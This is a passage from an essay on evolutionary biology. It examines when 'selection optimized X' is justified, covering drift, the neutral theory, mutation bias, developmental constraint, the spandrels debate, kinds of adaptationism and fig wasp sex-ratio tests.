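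How well "optimized for X" describes the spread of a mutation with this advantage depends on population size. In populations of 1,000, about five of every six such mutations that reach fixation would have been expected to do so without the advantage. In populations of a million, the advantage accounts for nearly all the fixations. The mutation is equally useful in both cases, so we can't tell from a trait's usefulness how much selection contributed to its spread.

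### The drift barrier

The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch argues that drift also limits how good a trait can get. As selection improves a trait, each further improvement usually brings a smaller advantage. Eventually the advantage is too small for selection to have much effect, and slightly harmful mutations undo improvements as fast as helpful ones add them. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier.

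For example, suppose that halving an enzyme's error rate raises fitness by 0.01, halving it again raises fitness by 0.005, and so on. Selection becomes weak compared with drift when the gain from the next halving, *s*, falls below about 1/(4*N*ₑ). In a species with an effective size of 10,000, *s* falls below this threshold after nine halvings. In a species with an effective size of ten million, it does so after nineteen, so the second species could end up with an enzyme about a thousand times as accurate.

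Lynch's main evidence is that species with small effective populations tend to make more errors per generation copying their DNA. Humans make roughly 50 times as many errors per DNA letter per generation as *E. coli*. This fits the drift barrier, though a human generation also involves many more cell divisions. If Lynch is right, "selection optimized human cells for copying DNA accurately" can be true in the sense that there was selection for accuracy, but we can't infer that human cells copy DNA as accurately as cells could.

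### The neutral theory

In 1968 Kimura proposed that drift, not selection, causes most evolutionary change in DNA and proteins. *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* breaks his neutral theory down into three claims:

- The vast majority of new mutations are either neutral or strongly harmful.
- Most of the differences that have become fixed between species are neutral.
- Selection on other genes nearby has a negligible effect on what happens to neutral variants.

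Kimura's colleague Tomoko Ohta extended the theory to slightly harmful mutations. In her version, according to *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory*, the effectiveness of selection depends on the balance between a mutation's effect and the strength of drift. As the table shows, a disadvantage of 0.0001 makes hardly any difference in a population of 1,000, but practically rules out fixation in a population of 100,000.

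The neutral theory predicts that neutral changes accumulate at the same rate in large and small populations. If a gene mutates neutrally at a rate of μ per copy per generation, a population of *N* diploid individuals produces 2*N*μ new neutral mutations each generation, and each has a 1/(2*N*) chance of fixation. Multiplying the two cancels the population size and leaves a rate of μ.

None of this shows how often visible traits evolve by drift. A mutation can be neutral because it does nothing, or because it changes the organism in a way that doesn't affect reproduction. Senckenberg's *Darwin or Kimura* says that Kimura at first applied his theory only to the first kind but eventually accepted that it could cover the second. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes the contribution of neutral evolution to visible traits as still poorly understood. So even if 95% of the DNA differences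 between two finch species were neutral, we couldn't conclude that the difference between their beaks was probably neutral.

### Kern and Hahn against Jensen and colleagues

In 2018, fifty years after Kimura proposed the neutral theory, Kern and Hahn argued in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* that the evidence for it had been unreliable from the beginning. One of their targets, according to The Molecular Ecologist's *Is the neutral theory dead?* (2018), was Kimura's argument that proteins evolve too fast for selection to be responsible. He relied on an estimate by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane of how many deaths it takes for selection to replace one allele with another, but other biologists challenged his calculation immediately. Kern and Hahn also hold that whole-genome data show adaptive variation nearly everywhere, within and between species, and that we can therefore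 "firmly reject" the theory's universality.

Jensen, Payseur, Lynch and colleagues (2018; in print 2019) replied to Kern and Hahn in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on* that Kimura and Ohta's founding ideas were correct. They described Kern and Hahn's position as probably a minority view.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The neutral theory is about most mutations, so showing that it doesn't hold for all of them doesn't refute it. Much of the evidence for widespread selection also concerns variants that are only close to a useful mutation on the chromosome. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* points out that such variants can be neutral in themselves. In Sober's terms, there is selection of them but not for them. The evidence of direct selection is also disputed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular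 evolution*, argue that selection against harmful mutations can distort the standard tests, including the McDonald–Kreitman test, and make it look as if helpful mutations had spread.

Kern and Hahn are right that drift needs evidence as much as selection does. Hahn explained in Quanta Magazine's *Neutral Theory of Evolution Challenged by Evidence for DNA Selection* (2018) that researchers can apply a neutral model without knowing the strength of selection or the population size. Neutrality is therefore a convenient starting assumption, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. Galtier (2024) reports in *Half a Century of Controversy* that the dispute now extends to almost every aspect of molecular evolution.

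### Beneficial mutations that never take over

A newer challenge comes from Jianzhi Zhang's group at the University of Michigan. In *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, Song and colleagues (2025) used experiments measuring the effects of thousands of mutations in yeast and *E. coli*. About 1% of the mutations that changed a protein were beneficial, but beneficial mutations are much more likely to reach fixation than neutral ones. Suppose 1% of mutations have our advantage of 0.0001 and 50% are neutral. In a population of a million, the beneficial ones would account for eight times as many fixations as the neutral ones. With the effects Song and colleagues used, beneficial mutations should account for about 99% of all fixed protein changes.

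When biologists compare the genomes of related species, however, they find far fewer signs of adaptation. Song and colleagues explain this by environmental change. A mutation that helps in one environment often does harm in the next, so it starts to spread but disappears before it can take over. According to the ICTS slides, a successful mutation needs about (2/*s*) ln(2*N*ₑ) generations to take over. For an advantage of 1% in a population of a million, that is about 2,900 generations, during which the environment can change a lot.

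To test this, the group let yeast evolve for 800 generations. Exame's *Mutações genéticas podem ser muito mais comuns do que se pensa* (2026) reports that some populations lived in constant conditions while others spent 80 generations in each of ten environments. Far fewer beneficial mutations became established in the changing environments. The researchers counted a mutation as beneficial if at least two of the 12 populations under the same treatment had mutations in the same gene. In their simulations, about 10% of the mutations that met this standard did so by chance.

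In their published reports, the reviewers were mostly favourable but objected to some claims. One thought the manuscript treated the neutral theory as "a bit of a straw man" and doubted that a few genes could represent whole genomes. Another pointed out that the measurements came from very artificial environments. A third worried that the largest dataset left out essential genes, in which mutations are more often lethal. Song and colleagues replied that fewer than 20% of the genes in yeast and *E. coli* are essential, so including them would hardly change the result. They also toned down their statement that the findings shook the theory's foundations.

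In his signed review, the biologist Olivier Tenaillon made perhaps the most important point, that the explanation works only if environments change at the right speed. If they change slowly, beneficial mutations have time to take over, and if they change very fast, the mutations hardly spread. Song and colleagues agree that very brief changes may have no effect and that the time scales need further study. *Deep mutational scans clarify the record of evolution* (2025), a comment in the same journal, was more positive, saying that the work reconciles the laboratory results with the long-term pattern.

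If this explanation is right, a pattern that looks neutral doesn't show that selection was absent. Selection could have been strong in almost every generation without adapting the population to any one environment for long. "Selection is optimizing this yeast for growth on this sugar" might then be true for 80 generations, even though "evolution optimized yeast for growth on this sugar" would be false.

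### Mutation bias

Selection can act only on variants that exist, and some arise more often than others. Many biologists used to think this made little difference to the direction of evolution. *Constructive neutral evolution* quotes Mayr, who called it completely wrong to suppose that evolution must wait for a favourable mutation, because sexual reproduction creates plenty of new combinations in every generation.

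Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus showed in 2001 that mutation can affect the direction of evolution when populations have to wait for new mutations. Suppose two mutations would both help a population, but the first to become established makes the other useless. Mutation 1 arises ten times as often, while mutation 2 has twice the advantage. If both arise rarely and the advantages are small, each one's chance of becoming established first is proportional to its mutation rate times its chance of fixation, which is roughly proportional to its advantage. The odds are therefore 10 × 1 to 1 × 2, so the less useful mutation becomes established first five times out of six. If both mutations are already common in the population, they compete directly, and mutation 2 will usually replace mutation 1.

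In Yampolsky and Stoltzfus's model, mutation bias affects which useful mutation gets the chance to spread, but that mutation then spreads because it is useful. In the Covid-19 virus, by contrast, mutation bias makes one RNA letter more common despite selection against it.

In 2022 Alejandro Cano and colleagues found that the kinds of mutation that arose more often also contributed more to adaptation in yeast, *E. coli* and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. *Molecular adaptation reflects taxon-specific mutational biases* (Gitschlag, Stoltzfus and McCandlish, 2025) extended the comparison to 14 species and 5,488 adaptive changes. One of its measures was the ratio of transitions to transversions. A transition swaps a DNA letter for the chemically similar one (A for G, or C for T), and a transversion swaps it for one of the other two. The ratio varies about tenfold between the species.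 If the ratio among one species' mutations is ten times as high as among another's, the fitted line predicts that the ratio among its adaptive changes will be about 6.6 times as high, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 17.

The correlation could be misleading if many of the "adaptive" changes were really neutral, since neutral changes follow the mutation rate. But when Gitschlag and colleagues assumed that 40% of them were neutral, the overall relationship remained. They also cite experiments in which altering the mutation rates changed which mutations drove adaptation, which is good evidence that mutation bias is a cause. Most of the data come from microbes evolving in laboratories, though, so mutation bias may matter less for the beaks of finches, which already vary a great deal.

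A match between mutation rates and evolutionary change therefore doesn't prove that the change was neutral, though biologists once thought it did. We can find out what mutation contributed by putting the alternative variants in direct competition. If the variant that usually evolves loses to one that mutation produces less often, selection between the two can't explain why the first usually evolves. "Selection optimized the bacterium for drug resistance" may still be true, but it doesn't follow that the bacterium has the best version of the protein.

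### Whether important genes mutate less

Biologists usually assume that mutations are no less likely where they would do harm. In 2022 J. Grey Monroe and colleagues reported an exception in thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Mutations were half as frequent within genes as outside them, and two-thirds less frequent in essential genes. They linked the pattern to chemical features of the DNA and its packaging, not to any ability of the plant to foresee which mutations will be harmful.

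Their finding would make it harder to detect selection. If an essential gene hardly changes over millions of years, we normally infer that selection has removed harmful mutations from it. But perhaps few mutations occurred there in the first place.

ScienceAlert's *Scientists Put a Controversial Idea About Evolution to The Test. It Failed* reports that in 2023, researchers from Nanjing University and the University of Bath reanalysed the data, could not reproduce the result, and blamed errors in identifying the mutations. Monroe and colleagues corrected part of their paper but maintained that the errors were too small to invalidate their conclusions. Laurence Hurst, one of the critics, then worked with Sofia Radrizzani on about 3,600 mutations in *E. coli* and 4,600 in yeast, from experiments designed to keep selection as weak as possible. Important genes didn't have a lower mutation rate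 in either species. In yeast, genes that the cell copies later mutated more often, so mutation rates do vary, though apparently not with a gene's importance.

Results from bacteria and yeast can't establish what happens in a plant. Still, Hurst and Radrizzani's method deals with the main difficulty, which is that organisms with a harmful mutation may die before anyone can count it. The original finding now looks doubtful, so it would be unwise to use it to explain why a gene hasn't changed.

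### Why simple forms are easy to find

Some forms may be common because many genotypes produce them. Iain Johnston and colleagues argued in 2022 that this favours simple and symmetrical forms, since they need fewer instructions. Suppose a genotype is a string of 100 zeros and ones. If a simple form depends on 10 of them, the other 90 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰ genotypes produce it. If a complicated form depends on 30, only 2⁷⁰ genotypes produce it. Random mutation is then about a million times as likely to produce the simple form.

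In one simulation, Johnston and colleagues rewarded clusters of self-assembling blocks for containing exactly 16 blocks, whatever their shape. There are about 13 million such shapes, and very few are highly symmetrical, yet evolution produced symmetrical ones far more often than their rarity would predict. They found a similar bias toward simplicity in the folded shapes of RNA molecules and in a model of how genes regulate one another.

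This is a plausible explanation for some of the symmetry in living things, but symmetry can also be useful. A bird with one wing longer than the other would fly badly. To separate the two explanations, we can generate random genotypes and count how often each form appears. RNA shapes in nature occur in roughly the proportions that random sequences produce, which suggests that selection didn't have to favour the common ones, though it may still have removed shapes that didn't work. If a form is much more common in nature than among random genotypes, selection becomes a better explanation.

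If a protein cluster is symmetrical only because mutation readily produces symmetrical clusters, then "Evolution optimized it for symmetry" is false. Selection may well still have favoured the cluster for what it does in the cell.

### Developmental constraint

Mutations affect an animal's body through the way it develops, and this limits which bodies are available to selection. In 1985, John Maynard Smith and colleagues defined a developmental constraint as a bias in which variants an organism produces, or a limit on how much it can vary, caused by its developmental system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* quotes their definition, which is the standard one.

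Centipedes are a good example of developmental constraint. Adults have between 15 and 191 pairs of legs, depending on the species, and the number is almost always odd. It is hard to see why 47 or 49 pairs would be better than 48 in so many species with such different ways of life. In 2004 Ariel Chipman and colleagues found a more likely explanation in the embryos of the coastal centipede *Strigamia maritima*. For most of the body, the embryo lays down its segments two at a time. If each extra step adds two segments, a centipede that starts with an odd number will also end with an odd number.

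Selection could produce the same pattern if embryos with even numbers often formed but died. To tell, we need to examine embryos before selection has had time to remove many of them. If we find hardly any even numbers, the explanation lies in development. We can also compare lineages that have the constraint with related lineages that don't, which the encyclopedia describes as one way to measure a constraint's influence. If the developmental explanation is right, relatives that add one segment at a time should have even numbers as well as odd ones.

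The definition of developmental constraint covers both forms that can't arise and forms that arise rarely. If centipedes with an even number of leg pairs were impossible, selection could never produce them, however useful they were. But biologists have occasionally found abnormal centipedes with an even number. If such variants are heritable, strong enough selection in a large population could still make them common, as happens with rare mutations. So a form's absence today doesn't show that it can't evolve.

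Some philosophers doubt that a strict limit can be a cause, and see it as the background against which selection works. A bias is easier to count as a cause because it makes some outcomes more probable. The distinction makes little difference here. If selection explains why a centipede has about 50 pairs of legs, and development explains why the number is odd, both help explain why it has 49.

Selection does seem to affect how many segments centipedes have. In Britain, *Strigamia maritima* has fewer segments in the north than in the south, which may be an adaptation to climate, though temperature during development could also contribute. So "natural selection optimized this population's number of legs for a cold climate" might be true if it means that selection favoured the best of the numbers that development could produce. If 48 pairs would be best, the population may be limited to 47 or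 49.

Development can also give one sex a trait because of selection on the other. The anthropologist Donald Symons proposed in 1979 that women have orgasms for this reason. The tissue involved forms in early embryos, before the sexes differ, and there was strong selection for orgasm in men because they need it to reproduce. According to the encyclopedia, Elisabeth Lloyd's 2005 analysis of the evidence supports Symons. Anyone who instead explains the trait by selection on women would have to show that orgasm helped women's female ancestors leave more descendants. If Symons is right, selection on men helped cause the trait in women, but selection didn't optimize women for it.

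## Gould and Lewontin's critique and the kinds of adaptationism

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained that biologists mentioned drift and developmental constraint, then explained one trait after another by selection anyway. They called this habit "the adaptationist programme". Like Darwin, they still regarded natural selection as the most important mechanism of evolution.

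### Spandrels and small front legs

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle below the dome, they leave a tapering triangular space that Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. A mosaic fills each of the four spaces, with an evangelist in the wide upper part and a man pouring water from a pitcher in the narrow part below. Gould and Lewontin argue that a dome on rounded arches leaves these spaces whether or not anyone decorates them, so it would be backwards to conclude from how well the pictures fit that the architect made the spaces to hold them.

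Their best biological example is *Tyrannosaurus*, whose front legs were too short to reach its mouth. A museum label in Boston suggested that the legs may have helped the animal get up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin don't doubt that it used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. If so, knowing what the animal did with its front legs would not explain why they were small.

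### How adaptive stories survive failure

According to Gould and Lewontin, adaptationists divide an organism into traits and explain each one as the best design for some job. If a trait turns out not to be the best design, they call it a compromise with the demands on other traits, and so explain its imperfections by selection too.

Dividing an organism into traits can itself be a mistake. The human chin forms where two growing regions of the jaw interact, so it may have no purpose of its own, even though it looks like something that could have one. It may be a by-product, like the triangular spaces that result when an architect places arches side by side.

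Gould and Lewontin's other main charge is that when one adaptive story fails, biologists simply replace it with another. In 1976 David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the real males were away. He did this once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and were aggressive to their mates. Later they were much less aggressive to both. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery while it can still cost them offspring.

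The males might simply have recognized the dummy. Gould and Lewontin point out that Barash could have checked this by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. Other researchers then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found no male aggression towards mates at any stage. They didn't question Barash's explanation, but suggested that replacement mates might be scarce for eastern bluebirds and plentiful for mountain bluebirds, which would make both results fit evolutionary theory.

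The new suggestion has some value, because someone could test it by counting the unmated females of each species. But nobody had done so, and the original result came from only two nests. Gould and Lewontin are right that consistency with natural selection is weak evidence for a particular story, since an imaginative biologist can nearly always think of a story that is consistent with it.

### Five alternatives

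The paper lists five kinds of explanation that biologists should consider besides direct adaptation:

| Alternative | Example |
|---|---|
| Neither selection nor adaptation | Drift fixes the less fit of two alleles |
| Selection acted on something else | Some flies and beetles reproduce as larvae because selection favoured rapid generations, and their larval shape is a by-product |
| Selection and adaptation come apart | Genetically identical corals grow into different shapes that suit the local current |
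| Selection found several solutions, none clearly better | Bahamian land snails have 12 combinations of ways to grow a white, thick, squat shell |
| The part was already there and became useful | A pattern that does nothing in most clams forms windows in one species, which let light through to the algae living inside |

Selection can also occur without adaptation, and this matters more for talk of optimizing than adaptation without selection, as in the corals. Lewontin imagined a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. Suppose each pair used to lay 100 eggs, of which two survived because food was limited. While the mutation is rare, a pair that lays 200 eggs has about four surviving offspring, so the mutation spreads. Once every pair lays 200 eggs, each again has two survivors. Selection favored laying more eggs, but the animals are no better at reproducing than before. If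 the extra young attract a predator, the population may even shrink.

### Exaptation

In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) reserve "adaptation" for a feature that selection built for its current role. They introduce the term "exaptation" for a feature that evolved for some other use, or for none, and later became useful in its current role. They call the current use of an adaptation its "function" and that of an exaptation its "effect".

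Darwin had already described a case. The bones of a young mammal's skull haven't yet fused, which makes it easier for the head to pass through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles also have unfused skulls, and they only have to break out of an egg. Darwin inferred that the unfused bones came from the way skulls grow and that mammals later took advantage of them.

One animal can have both adaptations and exaptations for the same activity. The black heron stands in shallow water and spreads its wings forward like an umbrella, and the shade helps it see fish. Its wings seem no different from those of related herons that don't fish this way, so they are exaptations for shading. The spreading behaviour appears to be inherited, and Gould and Vrba count it as an adaptation for fishing. "Selection optimized the heron for fishing in its own shade" may therefore be true of the behaviour but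 not of the wings.

The spotted hyena shows what can go wrong without the distinction. Females have a clitoris the size of a penis, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. In 1972 Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, wrote that he could think of no purpose for the feature except its use in these meetings, and inferred that it had evolved for them. Gould and Vrba suggest that selection instead favoured large, dominant females with high levels of male hormones, which enlarged the clitoris as a by-product. They admit that the reverse is possible, with selection favouring the enlarged clitoris and the other traits following as by-products. They object that Kruuk inferred the feature's origin from its use without considering that it might be a by-product.

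Origins are harder to study than uses, but we can sometimes find evidence of them. Gould and Vrba wrote that a feathered, running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers weren't adaptations for flight. Palaeontologists have since found many feathered dinosaurs that couldn't fly.

The word leaves some questions about purpose open. If herons whose wings cast poor shade now leave fewer offspring, selection is helping keep the wings as they are. On the view that recent selection determines function, shading could then be one of the wings' functions, although Gould and Vrba would still call it an effect.

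They also claim that most of what the human brain now does to help us survive is exaptation. They don't try to measure this, so "most" is a guess, but reading is a clear example. People have been writing for only about five thousand years, and for most of that time few could read, so selection didn't build our brains for reading, even though it built brains that can learn to read.

### Replies to the spandrels paper

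Many biologists thought that Gould and Lewontin had caricatured them. John Maynard Smith, who did much to bring optimality models into biology, pointed out in 1982 that anyone who builds such a model has to list the options it compares, and that this list already describes the developmental constraints. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins explain his answer in their 2006 survey of the debate.

Suppose a bird can lay up to nine eggs, and each chick's chance of surviving falls by 10 percentage points for every egg in the nest. With *n* eggs, the expected number of survivors is *n*(1 − 0.1*n*), which is highest at five eggs, with 2.5 survivors. If the birds lay four, the model is wrong somewhere. Perhaps laying the fifth egg weakens the mother. The comparison tests the model's assumptions about what the bird can do and how extra eggs affect the mother and chicks. It doesn't test whether selection optimizes,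 because the model is built on that assumption. Maynard Smith thought such models could be useful even if nature doesn't optimize, but he accepted that they would be useless if organisms weren't fairly well adapted.

This answers the charge that optimality models ignore constraints. It answers less well the charge that adaptationists replace each failed story with another, since they can usually rescue a model by adding another trade-off. Maynard Smith had already recognized this problem in 1978, when he reviewed optimality modelling in response to earlier articles by Lewontin. He said Lewontin's most damaging criticism was that such models are difficult to test.

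Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, defended looking for an adaptive explanation first on the grounds that this approach had worked. He claimed that asking what a structure is for had been the basis of every advance in physiology. "Every" is surely too strong, but the record is impressive, and it gives biologists some reason to keep looking for an organ's function after one wrong guess. But a physiologist who asks this question learns what the organ does now. As with the hyenas, we need other evidence to know how it originated.

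Mayr also argued that all five of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives ultimately depend on selection and so belong to the adaptationist programme. This isn't true of drift. Selection plays some part in the other four, but it may not fully explain the trait. For example, selection for rapid generations doesn't explain why a beetle larva that reproduces has the shape it has unless we also know how beetles develop.

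Daniel Dennett attacked the architectural example in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that builders knew several ways to fill the corners under a dome, and that those at St Mark's chose smooth triangular surfaces because they suited mosaics. If he is right, the supposed by-products were designed, and we can find this out only by asking what the builders wanted. The example was probably badly chosen, as he says. But we don't always have to think about design to recognize a by-product. Biologists explained the centipedes' odd numbers of leg pairs by watching embryos grow, without asking what an odd number might be good for.

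### Three claims under one name

Some of these replies miss their target because "adaptationism" covers several claims. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, distinguishes them:

- Empirical adaptationism says that selection is powerful and found nearly everywhere, that there are few constraints on variation, and that we can largely predict the results of evolution from selection alone.
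- Explanatory adaptationism says that the apparent design of organisms is the big question in biology, and that selection is the big answer.
- Methodological adaptationism says that biologists do best to approach organisms by looking for adaptation and good design.

None of these claims entails another. Godfrey-Smith uses Richard Dawkins as an example of someone who can hold the explanatory claim without the empirical one. If selection were responsible for only 1% of changes in DNA, Dawkins could say that this is the 1% that produced eyes and wings. For this reason, Dawkins treats the neutral theory as a separate controversy in *Constraints on Perfection*. He says adaptationists argue about effects on the organism that are big enough to see. But Godfrey-Smith notes that Dawkins and Dennett sometimes write as if they also accepted the empirical claim.

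Other combinations are possible too. George Williams thought selection was extremely important, but he called adaptation an "onerous" concept, which biologists should use only when they have to. He may therefore have accepted the empirical claim and rejected the methodological one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayr accepted the methodological and explanatory claims but explicitly rejected the empirical one. This is sensible if constraints are hard to detect directly, because biologists may be able to find them by looking at traits that fall short of the predicted optimum. And a biologist could believe that selection shaped nearly everything but think the main task is working out how species are related.

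Gould and Lewontin's five alternatives count against empirical adaptationism if they are common, but the paper gives examples rather than frequencies. The bluebird story counts against methodological adaptationism because it shows how researchers who look for adaptation first can end up looking for nothing else. The critique hardly affects explanatory adaptationism, whose defenders can accept that many traits are by-products as long as selection explains the well-designed ones.

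The explanatory claim is still open to dispute, because we can't observe which question in biology is the biggest. Dawkins and Dennett say it is design, because Darwin's answer removed the best argument for a divine designer. Godfrey-Smith agrees that this matters a great deal, but he thinks that it matters more to philosophy than to biology, and that biologists don't need to organize their work around it.

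### Seven kinds, or one

In 2008 the philosopher Tim Lewens divided adaptationism further, into seven kinds:

| Type | Lewens's kinds |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Pan-selectionism: selection explains most traits, because the fittest available variant usually takes over |
| | Good designism: evolution tends to produce well-designed organisms, and most lineages can readily evolve |
| | Gradualism: adaptations always result from selection acting on small variations |
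| Methodological | Weak: to recognize adaptations correctly, we have to start by assuming that every trait is one |
| | Strong: we have to start this way to find out the true status of any trait, adaptation or not |
| Explanatory | Adaptation is the big question, and selection is the answer |
| Epistemological | We can get good enough evidence to support hypotheses about what traits do and where they came from |

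The finer divisions are useful. For example, if the longest spines cacti could grow spread through the whole population but were still too short to protect the plants well, pan-selectionism would be true of the spines but good designism would be false.

Novick argues in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that all the other kinds rest on the explanatory one. Novick counts a view as adaptationist only if it conflicts with rivals such as structuralism, which explains organisms mainly by the forms that development can produce. A structuralist can accept that selection explains why a centipede has 49 pairs of legs rather than 47, as long as development explains why it doesn't have 48. The views conflict only if someone says without qualification that selection explains the centipede's legs, which treats the question of why it doesn't have 47 pairs as the one that matters. Novick makes the same argument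 about method. Looking for adaptations first may be the best way to find them, but it is the best way to begin evolutionary research only if adaptations are what we most want to find.

This explains much of why the debate lasted so long. Mayr could fit Gould and Lewontin's alternatives into his own programme because he cared about them only as far as they affected adaptation. Novick goes further and thinks explanatory adaptationism is indefensible, so we should give up every kind of adaptationism, but mostly leaves the defence of that view to other work.

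The argument seems too strong when applied to empirical adaptationism as Godfrey-Smith defines it, which includes the claim that there are few constraints on variation. Structuralists reject that claim regardless of which questions interest them. If centipede embryos turned out to produce even numbers of segments as readily as odd ones, the structuralist explanation of their legs would be false.

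### What "optimized for X" assumes

"Selection optimized the finches' beaks for cracking seeds" is an empirical claim about one trait. It means that there was selection for beaks that crack seeds well, and that no other beak available to the finches would have done better. This could be true even if most traits were by-products and adaptation were a minor topic in biology. A writer who has measured beaks and survival can therefore make the claim without accepting any general form of adaptationism.

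A writer who hasn't studied a trait usually argues that it is complicated or useful, so selection must have optimized it for something. This argument has to rely on the general empirical claim. The methodological claim can't support it, because even if adaptation is a good thing to look for first, that isn't evidence that we'll find it. The explanatory claim can't support it either, because even if only selection could have produced the eye, it doesn't follow that selection optimized the chin for anything.

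The word "optimized" can also imply too much even when the biology is right. Sober points out that light passing from air into water takes the quickest path between two points, but that identifying what light minimizes doesn't amount to describing an optimization. Similarly, we can find that a population ends up with the fittest beak available without claiming that anything was trying to improve the beak.

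The claim that "evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness" needs the most support, because it covers the whole organism. Pan-selectionism wouldn't be enough, since selection can favor the best of a few poor options. The claim needs something like good designism about humans in particular, with inclusive fitness as the measure of good design. It would also have to cover what people do with abilities, such as reading, that selection didn't build for their present use.

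## Testing an adaptive explanation

David Barash's explanation of how male bluebirds guard their mates survived when a repeat of his experiment did not reproduce his result, because other biologists could add an assumption that fit both results. An adaptive explanation is more convincing if it could easily have turned out wrong. Biologists can test one by predicting a number before they measure it, comparing DNA with what neutral evolution would produce, or letting organisms evolve in the laboratory.

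### Hamilton's prediction for fig wasps

A female fig wasp crawls into a fig, lays her eggs in the flowers inside and usually dies there. Her offspring mate within the fig before the daughters fly off to find figs of their own. If she is the only mother in the fig, her sons compete only with one another for mates, and a few of them can fertilize all their sisters. She would then have more grandchildren if she produced fewer sons and more daughters.

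In 1967 W. D. Hamilton worked out the best proportion of sons under these conditions, which biologists call local mate competition. If *n* mothers share a patch and lay equal numbers of eggs, the proportion should be

(*n* − 1)/(2*n*)

Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each, and we score each mother by her daughters plus the matings her sons get. If both have 50 sons, each scores 50 + 50, or 100. If one switches to 25 sons and 75 daughters, her sons make up a third of the males and get a third of the 125 matings (one per daughter), so her score rises to about 117. Once both mothers have 25 sons, each scores 150, and neither can do better by changing alone. A mother who switched to 20 or 30 sons would score about 149.

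In general, if one mother has a proportion *r* of sons and the others have *s*, her score per egg is

(1 − *r*) + *r* × [(1 − *r*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)] / [*r* + (*n* − 1)*s*]

The fraction is the number of females per male in the fig. When *r* equals *s* at the best proportion, a small change in *r* makes no difference to the score. This gives 1 − 2*r* − 1/*n* = 0, which is Hamilton's formula.

The formula needs a correction for inbreeding. In wasps, fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons. When brothers mate with sisters, mothers become more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons, so selection favors a larger share of daughters. The correction is to multiply the formula by (1 + *F*)/(1 + 2*F*), where *F* measures inbreeding on a scale from 0 to 1.

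| Mothers in the fig | Sons, no inbreeding | Sons, *F* = 0.2 | Sons, *F* = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Hamilton's model assumes that every daughter finds a mate, so he took the zeros to mean that a lone mother would have just enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

The biologist Edward Allen Herre tested the corrected formula on three fig wasp species in Panama in 1985. He counted the dead mothers in each fig and estimated each species' inbreeding from how many mothers usually shared a fig. The proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers, and for a given number of mothers it was lower in the more inbred species. Herre extended the comparison to thirteen species in *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios* (1987) and found qualitative agreement with the theory for broods with one or two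 mothers.

### Where the wasps miss the prediction

*Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (2022) reviews 36 data sets on 25 species. The proportion of sons fell from one-mother to two-mother broods in only two of 33 data sets, so the predicted rise holds up very well. But the proportion was slightly lower than predicted, on average by 0.015 in broods with two mothers and 0.043 in broods with three. With three mothers, 17 of 20 species had fewer sons than predicted. Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, had already found that the proportion of sons was consistently below the predicted values.

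When the wasps' sex ratios deviate from the model's predictions, the wasps may be poorly adapted or the model may be wrong. Herre, Carlos Machado and Stuart West discuss this problem in *Selective Regime and Fig Wasp Sex Ratios* (2001) and offer a partial answer. Across 15 species, they found the fewest deviations, and the least variation between individuals, in the situations that the wasps met most often. We should expect this if selection shaped the behaviour, because selection has had more opportunities to correct mistakes in common situations. We would have no particular reason to expect an error in the model to produce the same pattern.

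Researchers had also miscounted the mothers. In *Cryptic species of fig-pollinating wasps*, Molbo, Machado and colleagues (2003) used genetic markers to identify the mothers of the offspring in 46 figs that each contained more than one dead female. Only ten of these broods had more than one mother, and five of the ten combined two species that biologists had taken for one. The wasps fitted the predictions significantly better once the researchers used the correct number of mothers.

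This supports Hamilton's formula less than it seems to, because the formula supplied predictions for only ten of the 46 broods. The other 36 had one mother, and for these Molbo and colleagues used the average from 75 other figs with a single female as the expected value. Those 36 broods could show only that mothers whose companions left no offspring behave like mothers who were alone.

The prediction for lone mothers is hard to test, because nobody knows exactly how many sons are "just enough". Sons make up about 12% of the brood on average across 39 species. Besides mating, they have to chew a tunnel through the wall of the fig so that the females can leave. In one species, a single male succeeds 63% of the time and four males succeed 89% of the time.

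The wasps may also be following a much simpler rule than the theory suggests. Females typically lay mostly sons first and then mostly daughters. Suppose each lays 20 sons and then up to 180 daughters, in a fig with room for 200 eggs. A lone mother has 10% sons. If two mothers share the fig, each has room for only 100 eggs and has 20% sons. With four mothers, each has 40% sons. The proportion rises roughly as Hamilton predicted, though no wasp has responded to the number of mothers. The 2022 review finds that in about half the species studied, each female also lays a greater number of sons when she shares a fig.

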